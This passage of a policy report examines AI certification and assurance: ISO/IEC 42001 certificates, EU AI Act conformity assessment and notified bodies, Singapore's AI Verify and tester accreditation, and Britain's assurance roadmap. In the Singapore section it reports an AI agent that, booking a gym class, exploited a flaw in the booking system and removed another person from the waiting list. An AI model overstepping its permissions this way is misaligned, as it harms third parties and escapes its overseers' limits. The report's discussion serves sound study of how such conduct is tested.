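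The ISO clause on risk assessment addresses the part of NIST's Measure 2.6 that calls for regular evaluation. Measure 2.6 also calls for a demonstration that the system is safe, but a risk assessment can consist entirely of paperwork. The guidance on testing could produce such a demonstration if the company adopts that control and sets demanding criteria. None of the four entries requires a company to show that its system can fail safely.

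The match for Govern 1.7 is weaker still. The control behind the listed guidance sets monitoring, repairs, updates and support as the minimum and does not mention retiring a system. The Bureau of Indian Standards text does include decommissioning elsewhere, in a control on recording which staff and skills the company uses at each stage, but that record does not provide a procedure for switching off an agent that still holds passengers' bookings.

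Even if every match in the crosswalk were good, an ISO certificate would not show that a company achieves the AI RMF's outcomes. Suppose the seller left out the control on testing and its auditor accepted the reason. The seller would keep its certificate, and the crosswalk would still pair Measure 2.6 with the guidance for the missing control. Scope causes a similar problem, since meeting a clause for one agent proves nothing about another agent outside the boundary. Conversely, a company could achieve every outcome in the AI RMF without a statement of applicability, and an ISO auditor would have to record a nonconformity.

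Some mappings are more informative. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) uses a method that NIST published to compare ISO/IEC 42001 with a private catalogue of security controls. It labels how each pair of entries relates and prints "No Relationship" where nothing matches, so readers can see the gaps. However, the mapping compares only the two texts and doesn't show what any company does.

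### What the certificate covers

AWS's certificate names four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers. The certificate concerns how AWS manages that service and does not show that any model on it passed a safety test. "No findings" in the surveillance audit means that the auditor recorded no failure to meet the standard, not that Textract made no errors in reading documents. ServiceNow, which sells software for running business processes, says in a footnote to its own announcement that its certificate applies only to the management system that supports its AI.

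Anthropic's announcement is easier to misread because it lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements of its certified framework. An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 can confirm that a company has such a process and follows it, but does not have to repeat the tests or judge whether the results are good enough for the public. Neither the announcement nor the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register of security credentials, gives the scope of the certification. To find it, a customer has to open the certificate, which Anthropic makes available through its Trust Center.

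*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) divides governance into five layers, from laws at the top through standards, testing procedures, and tools and metrics to certification. ISO/IEC 42001 is in the second layer. The third includes documents such as ISO/IEC 24029-2, which gives a method for assessing the robustness of neural networks. A certifier can certify a management system against ISO/IEC 42001 without using any particular test from the third or fourth layer.

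ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product certifier to use the management-system certificate as one input, to avoid repeating work, and then examine the product itself. For the airline, this combination would be considerably more useful than the management-system certificate alone, provided that the product standard covered refunds.

### Certification as a bridge between countries

Announcements of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are much easier to find than totals. The annual ISO Survey counts management-system certificates worldwide, but Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), which gives its results for sixteen standards, does not include ISO/IEC 42001. It lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) and 1,474,118 for ISO 9001 (quality management). The ISO 9001 total was 76 percent higher than the previous year's 837,978, which more likely reflects fuller reporting than a surge in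 new certificates. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) counts accredited certificates that were valid on 31 December 2025, so it excludes those issued by unaccredited firms.

The number of certifiers is growing. BSI has called the market crowded, and O'Bannon (2026), in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, reports another entrant in July 2026, the accounting firm Aprio.

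Much of the appeal of ISO/IEC 42001 certification is that the alternatives are disorganized. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites datasets with more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects and more than 200 American laws and regulations. Companies that work across borders are unsure which rules to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance. The report's plan for standards bodies would make certification and assurance "the unifying layer". One audit could then serve customers in many countries, and there are already accreditation agreements under which those countries could recognize the result. India has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 word for word, which shows that countries with different laws can at least use the same text.

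The people making this case have some stake in it. Google's charitable arm funded the report, and Google holds a certificate. One of the report's four authors is head of AI policy at Armilla AI, which sells AI assessments and insurance. The four declare no conflicts of interest, and their description of the disorder is hard to dispute despite these ties.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate serves as commercial evidence across borders, but no regulator has to accept it. In the EU, it does not establish compliance with the AI Act, for which European bodies are writing separate standards. CEPA expects many companies to end up with both. Large companies can absorb the duplication, but small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

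Doubts about auditors' competence are more serious, because if an accreditor is too lenient with a certifier, that certifier's certificates are still accepted in every country that honours the mutual recognition agreement. A company that expects difficulty with a strict certifier can look abroad for a more lenient one. ISO/IEC 42006 should narrow the differences between certifiers, but they still decide how much their auditors must know about AI and can set that requirement low.

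An accreditor could check whether this happens by adapting Gujarat's backchecks. It would send a second team to audit the same management system and compare the two lists of nonconformities. Some disagreement would be normal, but if the second team regularly found major failures that the first had missed, buyers would have good reason to discount the certificates, whichever accreditor's mark they carried.

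## The EU AI Act: conformity assessment with legal effect

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes conformity assessment a condition of sale for high-risk AI systems, whereas no company needs an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to sell an AI system. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its *provider*, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must show that it meets the Act's requirements. For most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself, and no outsider checks the result before the system is sold.

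These requirements do not yet apply to providers. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and on 2 August 2027 for those in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its preamble attributes the change to delays in the technical standards and in member states' work to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements the Act depends on.

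Systems already on sale when the duty begins are exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the deadline can keep selling identical units without an assessment. This gives providers a reason to rush products to market in late 2027, although the exemption may not last long for frequently redesigned software. Providers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

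### Which systems need an outside assessor

Article 43 of the AI Act, as amended by the Omnibus, sets the conformity assessment procedure for each type of system. A provider can identify which procedure applies by answering four questions in order.

1. *Is the system part of a regulated product?* An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of, say, a lift, or is itself a medical device, and the law on that product requires a third-party assessment. The provider then follows the procedure in the product law, with the AI Act's requirements added, even if the system also fits question 2 or 3.
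2. *Is it a biometric system?* This category covers remote identification, sorting people by biometric traits, and emotion recognition. The provider needs a notified body, an assessor that a member state has designated, unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own "common specifications". In that case it may choose to assess itself.
3. *Does it serve one of the seven other listed areas?* These include education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The provider assesses itself, and the procedure has no role for a notified body.
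4. *None of these?* The Act requires no conformity assessment.

For vehicles, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery, the EU will instead write the AI requirements into the laws on those products.

The airline's refund agent ends up at question 4. If the seller adapts the same software to rank applicants for cabin-crew jobs, it becomes an employment system, and the seller assesses it itself. If the refund agent also infers from callers' voices how angry they are, it becomes an emotion recognition system, and the seller needs a notified body until there are harmonised standards to apply. Only the anger detector gets an outside check, even though the hiring tool could do people more lasting harm.

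Providers also have some control over whether the path applies to them. A system in a listed area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes and documents this judgement, then registers the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form, but authorities can still ask to see the provider's reasoning.

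For products, the high-risk classification depends on laws that mostly predate the AI Act. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps every procedure in those laws to the products it covers. Its four authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, which has an interest in outside assessment. The paper gives the example of custom-made medical devices, most of which do not need third-party assessment, including some in the riskier device classes. An AI safety component in such a device is therefore not high-risk under the AI Act, so its maker is exempt from the Act's high-risk requirements as well as from third-party assessment.

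The Omnibus closed another gap that Jacobs and colleagues had identified. The original Act required product assessors to examine an AI system's technical documentation, but did not always require them to examine the provider's quality management. The Commission's draft amendment would have added the quality review but dropped the documentation review. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would let some systems through without anyone assessing the system itself. The final text requires both reviews. However, some product laws let manufacturers avoid third-party assessment by following harmonised standards, and manufacturers keep that option if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

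### How a provider checks itself

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* briefly describes the self-assessment procedure, called *internal control*. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act. It then examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements for risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Finally, it checks that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. If satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which also appears on toys and phone chargers.

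For the hiring tool, the seller would decide which groups of applicants to compare, run the comparison and judge whether any difference is acceptable. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the specific figures to standards and providers.

Jacobs and colleagues object that internal control happens only once. A system that continues to learn can drift, and a single inspection is weak evidence of how a hard-to-predict model will behave, so they think a conclusive assessment must also cover the provider's organisation and its monitoring after sale. Under internal control, nobody outside the company periodically checks either of these. VDE, a German engineering association, notes that a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance. This exception is practical for systems that learn, but it lets the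 provider make another judgement about its own product.

### How a notified body gets its status

A body that wants to assess AI systems applies to the notifying authority in its member state. It must be independent of the providers it assesses and employ people who understand the relevant kinds of AI. Accreditation is the preferred way to prove competence. Europe's association of accreditors recommends ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, because the assessment covers technical documentation as well as management. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. Under Article 30, they have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it is not.

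The designation covers only particular kinds of system. The European Union added a list of codes for product types, the three biometric uses and the underlying technology. AI agents come under a code for emerging technologies, so a body with only the code for image and video systems could not assess one.

Member states organise the authorities differently. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Cyprus has made its Commissioner of Communications both the notifying authority and the market surveillance authority, which polices products after sale, while Finland divides the work among several authorities.

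### What it examines, and how it can lose its status

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system, then the system's technical documentation, and afterwards periodically audits the quality management system. It can see the training and test data where relevant. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must run adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters. If the training data fail the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

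The provider must also declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, according to the text of the annex published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A company therefore cannot apply to several assessors at once and keep the most favourable result, but it can still apply first to the one it expects to be most lenient.

The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates to four years for the listed uses and five for products, and providers can renew them after a reassessment. The notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not correct the problem in time. Providers can appeal the body's decisions.

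The state can also act against the assessor. If a notified body stops meeting the requirements for notified bodies or neglects its duties, the notifying authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation, depending on how serious the failure is. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36*, the body then tells the affected providers within ten days, and the authority assesses what the failure means for certificates already issued. A notified body that skipped its periodic reviews, as TRUSTe did, could lose its right to issue certificates.

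None of this removes the conflict of interest, because the provider normally chooses and pays its notified body, just as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. The only exceptions are some systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities and EU institutions, for which a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

The Omnibus created another exception, which makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for third-party assessments of high-risk systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and of those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and can withdraw the work immediately if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the assessor directly but no longer chooses it. The Gujarat reform also took that choice away from the audited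 firm, but it included random assignment and repeat measurements, which the AI Act does not provide for. The exception will cover few systems, since it excludes most AI in regulated products and most of the listed uses don't require third-party assessment.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act's requirements are broad, and European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail. A *harmonised standard* is one that these bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, systems that follow it gain a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat them as meeting the requirements the standard covers until someone shows otherwise. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that does not follow them must prove compliance another way.

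For biometric systems, who carries out the assessment also depends on harmonised standards. Every provider needs a notified body until the standards exist and it applies them in full, at which point it can switch to internal control. The standards could therefore reduce outside assessment at the same time as they make the requirements specific enough for an outsider to check.

ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not published it in the Official Journal as a standard for the AI Act. It also differs from what the Act requires, since certified companies set their own risk criteria and scope. The draft European standard for quality management, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, ties the management system to the particular AI systems that a provider intends to sell or put into use. It defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers,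 so a provider could not meet its quality target by lowering it.

The draft standard prEN 18286 was the first of the requested standards to reach the public enquiry stage, according to the law firm CMS's commentary *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. An annex maps its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001, so companies certified to that standard can adapt much of what they already have. But following prEN 18286 alone would not exempt a biometric provider from assessment by a notified body. It covers the duty to manage quality, whereas the choice of assessment procedure depends on standards for the system's own properties, such as its accuracy and data. In July 2026, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) still described the new deadlines as allowing time for the standards to be published.

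### Too few assessors

A reliable count of the notified bodies designated for AI is hard to find, but several signs point to a shortage. In October 2025, the association of notified bodies for medical devices warned that a lack of organisations able to review AI devices could hinder the Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* attributed part of the delay in designation to member states that had not yet appointed the authorities responsible for it.

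In response, the European Union allowed bodies already designated under a product law, such as the one on medical devices, to assess AI in those products without a separate AI designation if their existing one covered independence, competence and suitable staff. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for the AI designation, and can use a single application for both where the product law allows it. This should prevent a gap when the product rules begin in August 2028. It helps much less with biometrics, where no older product law has designated assessors and the duty begins eight months sooner.

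### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Neither procedure applies to general-purpose models as such. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, but the Act does not require an outside evaluator. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Under its safety chapter, signatories should have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators should have expertise in the risk concerned, adequate information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets.

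The code lets a developer go without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. In the second case, the developer should allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer picks the evaluators, and the code does not set up any body to accredit them.

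Signing the code has limited legal effect. Developers can use a code that the Commission has judged adequate to help demonstrate compliance, but the European Union states in the Omnibus that such codes do not give a presumption of conformity. It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a legally binding act. Schwab and colleagues point out that the code binds only its signatories and that no harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists yet. The most capable AI models therefore face looser outside checks than an AI component in a lift.

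### Self-assessment elsewhere

Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found 136 provisions on evaluating and verifying AI in sixteen of them, including the EU. Ninety provisions provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions offer a choice between the two, but at least 60 provide for self-assessment with no independent alternative. The count gives a sentence in a national strategy the same weight as an article of the AI Act. It also covers only what governments have written down, which may differ from how companies behave.

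Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law, and two of those apply to the company that built the model: the AI Act's evaluation duty and an article in South Korea's framework law on AI. A third is the AI Office's new role in conformity assessment. The survey describes the AI Office as performing these assessments itself, but under the final Omnibus text, the Commission entrusts them to notified bodies.

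The great majority of provisions also name a mechanism without setting a benchmark or a condition for failure. Safety testing is the most common mechanism, appearing in 21 provisions. A third party hired under a provision without these criteria would have to set its own pass mark or accept the company's.

Where governments do include independent checks, they have usually borrowed them from another field. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, wants licensed financial firms to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year, which is ordinary supplier management applied to a new product. Draft laws in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors.

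The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own commercial laws, has the most explicit certification scheme in the survey. Its data protection commissioner, a public authority with legal powers, could already accredit certification bodies. A 2026 framework extends that arrangement to AI under Regulation 10 of the zone's data protection rules, with the commissioner accrediting the certifiers that examine AI systems.

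The framework is formally mandatory but applies only in the free zone, and it adds no limits of its own on what AI systems may do. Schwab and colleagues found that all its operative requirements are duties to assess, while the condition being assessed, which concerns retaining control of the system, comes from the zone's 2023 data protection regulations. Dubai could set up certification quickly because the legal requirement and the power to accredit already existed. The EU is trying to create new standards, authorities and a group of assessors all at once.

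### The case for and against self-certification

The preamble to the AI Act explains why the Act limits third-party assessment, at least at first. Professional certifiers' experience was in product safety, and hiring or exam-marking software poses different kinds of risk. An assessor who knows how lifts fail may have little to add on whether a model treats older applicants fairly. The provider already has the data, the engineers and the test results.

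A related argument is that there are too few notified bodies. If every provider of a listed system needed one in December 2027, there would be long queues. Large companies could wait and pay, but the small and medium-sized companies that make up most of the EU's businesses would find both harder. Delay can also reduce safety, because a provider that has to wait months for approval of a substantial change has a reason to postpone improvements. Long queues would also put pressure on the authorities to designate weak assessors.

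Supporters can also argue that a self-declaration under the Act carries much more weight than a promise on a website. The provider signs a legal document and must keep the evidence. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter premises, examine records, order access to the AI system, impose fines and have a product withdrawn. National authorities have comparable powers over other systems. Jacobs and colleagues note that the CE mark does not protect a company from product liability. A careless provider may therefore also have to compensate the people it injures.

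How well these penalties deter depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose the seller of the hiring tool saves €200,000 by skipping its bias tests and would pay €5 million if an authority found out. If the seller considers only money, the fine deters it only when the chance of discovery is above 4 percent. People notice when a lift fails, but an applicant whom the software unfairly ranks 300th probably never learns of it, and neither does the authority unless it investigates. Product liability helps little, since it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a job that someone should have been offered.

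Carnahan and Phelps give three conditions for self-declaration: low risk, deterrent penalties, and the power to take a product off the market. Internal control does not meet the first, because the Act applies it to systems classed as high-risk. The other two depend on active authorities, and the EU postponed the rules partly because member states had been slow to establish those authorities. The best remaining reason for relying on internal control is the shortage of competent assessors, which weakens as a reason as more assessors qualify.

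Jacobs and colleagues cite scholars who object to leaving third-party assessment under the Act to private bodies hired by the companies they assess. The Gujarat audits support this objection, since the state had certified those auditors too. An honest self-assessment followed by a surprise inspection could protect job applicants better than a certificate from an assessor who hopes the same client will hire it again in four years. It would also be cheaper, because inspectors need to visit only a sample of providers.

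Under Article 43(6), which Springlex reproduces, the Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the seven other listed areas. The Commission must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It will have little evidence about internal control until providers begin to use it in 2027.

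## Singapore and the United Kingdom: public support for private testers without a state certificate

Singapore and the United Kingdom face the same shortage of competent assessors as the EU. Both governments want more private testers, but neither certifies AI systems under the programmes described here or requires anyone to hire a tester. Singapore has published free testing methods, introduced testers to companies that needed them and, in October 2026, accredited its first five testers. The United Kingdom chose to start with standards for assessors' skills and conduct, which it was still developing in late 2026.

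### AI Verify

AI Verify is a free method for documenting and testing AI. It comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and is run by IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* covers 11 governance principles, such as transparency, fairness and human oversight. For each principle, it lists the desired outcomes, the processes that should achieve them, and the documents that would prove a company followed those processes. Companies work through these *process checks* in a spreadsheet or, for generative AI, in a software tool that also writes a summary report. For human oversight, the seller of the airline's agent might file its rule that an employee must approve large refunds and a log of the approvals.

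AI Verify also includes technical tests, which measure the system's performance directly. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) covers a fictional company's credit-risk model, which sorts borrowers into two groups. The 71-page report combines test results with documentary evidence about how the company built and used the model.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Verify testing ecosystem* notes that the software runs entirely on a company's own computers and that its reports give no pass or fail grade. Companies are probably more willing to try AI Verify because they can use it without showing their data to anyone. But without a grade, the airline would have to decide for itself whether a false refund rate of 3 percent or 0.3 percent was acceptable. If the seller runs the software alone, the result is a self-assessment in a format that a government agency designed.

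The foundation describes the framework as aligned with others from the EU, the G7, the OECD and the United States. This alignment lets a company reuse the evidence it gathered for AI Verify when an American customer asks about the NIST AI RMF. But it is weak evidence of any system's quality, since neither AI Verify nor NIST's framework sets a pass mark.

### Seventeen applications and sixteen testers

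In February 2025 IMDA and the foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 companies already using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot covered ten industries, with participants from Singapore and eight other places. The results came out in May 2025, along with 17 case studies.

The testers examined whole applications rather than the underlying models. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives two reasons. First, tolerance for error depends on the use, and is lower in a clinic than in a customer-service chatbot. Second, an application connects a model to a company's data, processes and other software, and any of those connections can fail. A faulty database link could cause the airline's agent to disclose one passenger's booking to another, even if the underlying model had passed every safety test.

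The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVF sandbox overview* (2025) later listed the techniques the foundation expects such testers to know. These include benchmarking, which scores a system on a fixed set of tasks, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. Testers may also use software to generate test cases and grade the answers. They then need to calibrate the grader against human judgement, because a grader that has the same weaknesses as the application will pass its mistakes.

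Testers could not fully automate their work. IMDA and the foundation reported that testers needed human experts at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results (EDB, *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*). A testing firm can write software that compares a medical summary with the patient's record, but someone with clinical training has to judge which omissions are dangerous. Relying on experts makes testing expensive and hard to scale. It also limits how far a published method can standardise the work, because two testers with the same instructions may consult experts who disagree.

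The pilot could not show how often that happens because it paired deployers with testers and did not have several firms test the same application independently. The participants also volunteered. The pilot is good evidence about what testing involves, but much weaker evidence about whether a buyer can rely on any one tester's verdict.

### From guidance to accredited testers

IMDA turned the lessons into a Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the first version covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to adversarial attack. IMDA consulted on the kit in 2025 and released it in January 2026.

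A permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, replaced the pilot on 7 July 2025. Its aims include informing new testing standards and helping a viable assurance market grow (OECD, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026). Applicants must add to what IMDA and the foundation already know, for example by bringing an AI agent or an industry that the pilot did not cover.

In April 2026 Singapore also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says the proposal builds on AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the sandbox, and should make results easier to reproduce and compare. If other countries adopt the standard, accreditors will be able to assess laboratories against a common testing procedure, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not provide.

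The second starter kit, published on 14 October 2026, is for agents. Its four steps are to identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. Testers examine both the result and how the agent reached it. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) explains that this means checking which tools the agent used, what information it opened, what it decided and whether it kept within its permissions. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent in Australia that a user had asked to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place would have counted this as a success. The airline's agent could also issue the correct refund after reading files it had no permission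 to open.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, helped develop the agent kit. Their experience makes the guidance more practical, but some of the companies also sell agents, so they have an interest in tests that their products can pass.

None of these documents identified which testing firm a company should hire. The Edge Singapore reported that Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said deployers naturally ask "who can I trust as a tester?" In May 2026 she announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP), which the foundation runs. The first five accredited firms, named on 14 October, are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

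The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* requires a firm to offer testing of generative AI applications as a service, so selling testing software alone is not enough. The foundation checks the testing services the firm claims to offer against guidelines such as the Starter Kit, and reviews the firm's track record, finances, operational capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation lasts twelve months, and a firm that renews must meet any updated standards. Ng explained in AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) that accreditation covers only specific testing competencies. A firm accredited to test chatbots for hallucination may therefore have shown nothing about its ability to test agents.

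AI TAP does not certify AI systems. The foundation warns buyers that a tester's assessment covers a defined set of risks at one moment and omits later updates, differences in deployment, and the risks of connecting a system to other companies' software. The buyer is still responsible for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These exclusions matter a great deal for the airline because its agent depends on a booking system and a payment system.

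AI TAP also differs from the accreditation behind ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A separate body, the Singapore Accreditation Council, runs the national scheme for accrediting laboratories, which is described in its *SAC-SINGLAS 001* (2026). The foundation wrote its own criteria for AI TAP, and its description of the programme mentions neither ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratories, nor any agreement for other countries to accept the result. A buyer in London may therefore see the accreditation only as a respectable reference from Singapore.

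Unlike TRUSTe, the foundation charges no fees for applications or accreditation, so it loses no income when it refuses a firm. But it has another reason to be lenient, because it also wants to increase the supply of testers and introduce them to customers. The company under test still chooses its tester, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform.

### What Britain thinks is wrong with the market

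The British government treated AI testing as an industry with export potential. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan for the private market. *Assurance* is the British term for measuring, evaluating and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. The roadmap counts more than 524 companies in the market, with a combined value added of about £1.01 billion in 2024, and says this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. That would require growth of about 30 percent a year for eleven years. A June 2026 announcement repeated DSIT's figure, which is nearly nineteen times the 2024 value, but also included a prediction of sixfold growth over a decade by an official of techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The two forecasts differ too much to be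 of much use. DSIT also acknowledges that independent third parties make up a relatively small part of the market.

DSIT identified four weaknesses. The first is that buyers have no agreed way to tell good assurance from bad. Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, a law firm's commentary, adds that the existing certifications for AI assurance lacked accreditation from UKAS, the national accreditor. The second is that firms struggle to find people who understand machine learning, law and ethics, data governance, and technical standards.

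The third problem is access to information. An assessor may need to know what the system should and should not do, its inputs and outputs, its algorithm and parameters, and who can change it. Companies withhold this information to protect commercial secrets or security, or because they do not realise that an auditor needs it. DSIT's possible remedies include technical means of giving auditors access, transparency standards and guidelines on sharing information. Guidelines would help a company that does not know what to provide, but would do little to make a company disclose information it wants to hide.

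The fourth weakness is innovation, because assurance methods may fall behind the systems they assess. DSIT promised an £11 million fund for new methods. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes the fund as a response to the novel risks of transformative AI. The first round of applications was due to open in spring 2026.

### Certify the person, the process or the firm

DSIT considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), sets out the arguments for and against each.

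| Option | What it would vouch for | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual's knowledge, skills and experience | Clients can see that staff are qualified; assessors get a career path | Needs new courses and examiners; AI changes quickly; a regulated professional body may be premature |
| Process certification | One method, such as a bias audit or a performance test | Quickly makes some work more consistent; may open foreign markets | Costly for small firms; hard to set standards, which may soon be out of date |
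| Accreditation by UKAS | A firm's competence, impartiality and consistency | Gives firms a credible mark; rests on global standards | Those standards are still few and narrow |

DSIT judged professionalisation the most promising near-term option, according to *UK Roadmap Targets Quality, Skills, and Innovation* (Werner, 2025), an article from the AI audit firm BABL AI. Going by the table, this is probably because both alternatives need technical standards that hardly exist, whereas a group of experts can begin at once on a code of ethics or a list of skills. This fits earlier government research. In *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature. The unit still recommended discussing certification early, so that the scheme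 and the standards could develop together.

Professional qualifications address the shortage of skills but do much less about incentives, which remained a problem among Gujarat's qualified pollution auditors. A code of ethics could forbid AI auditors from skewing findings to please clients, but someone would have to detect breaches and be able to punish them. Accountants have professional bodies that can discipline members. DSIT thought it might be too soon for a regulated equivalent in AI, so the first code will be voluntary.

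Singapore in effect combined the second and third options. AI TAP assesses a firm, as accreditation would, and checks its specific testing services, much as process certification would. It also addresses several of DSIT's objections. Free applications reduce the cost to small firms, yearly renewal lets the criteria change, and the Starter Kit provides a benchmark before international standards are ready. Singapore could move faster because it accepted a local mark based on its own guidance. Britain wants a profession that other countries will respect, which is harder to set up and may eventually be worth more.

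### What Britain had delivered by late 2026

The main body that DSIT had promised, the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists founding members including BCS (the chartered institute for IT, which leads the group), UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Several already sell or oversee qualifications and certificates, so they know how to build a profession but would also benefit from a new market for both. The Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts provide some balance.

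The consortium has an initial term of one year to write the voluntary code of ethics, create a skills framework, and map the information that assurance providers need from their clients. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) calls these the building blocks of a future professional certification scheme, which would probably start with AI auditing because auditing is the most mature part of the market. The first results are therefore due around June 2027, and certification will come later.

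In September, BCS was still calling on the AI industry to professionalise (O'Sullivan, 2026: *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*). On 30 November, techUK published *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), on trust, accountability and skills in essential services. The government's website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the previous Starmer government, although the consortium's work does not depend on new legislation.

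The accreditation option has advanced partly by another route. In November 2025, BSI (2025) announced UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, but that accreditation does not cover firms that test what an AI system does.

### India's fairness standard

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre published TEC 57050:2023, a voluntary standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. Agarwal and Nene place it in two of their five layers, as both a set of requirements and a procedure for checking them, and they note that it also covers certification. Agarwal works for India's Department of Telecommunications, so he knows the standard well but is not a disinterested judge of it.

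A fairness rating gives a buyer a more specific answer than an AI Verify summary without a grade. Private testers can also turn it into a service more easily, because they know what question the client is paying to have answered. But it has the limitation that Carnahan and Phelps illustrated with their coffee pot, since an airline could learn that its agent treats passengers of different backgrounds alike without learning how often the agent pays out false refunds.

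### What a private tester gains

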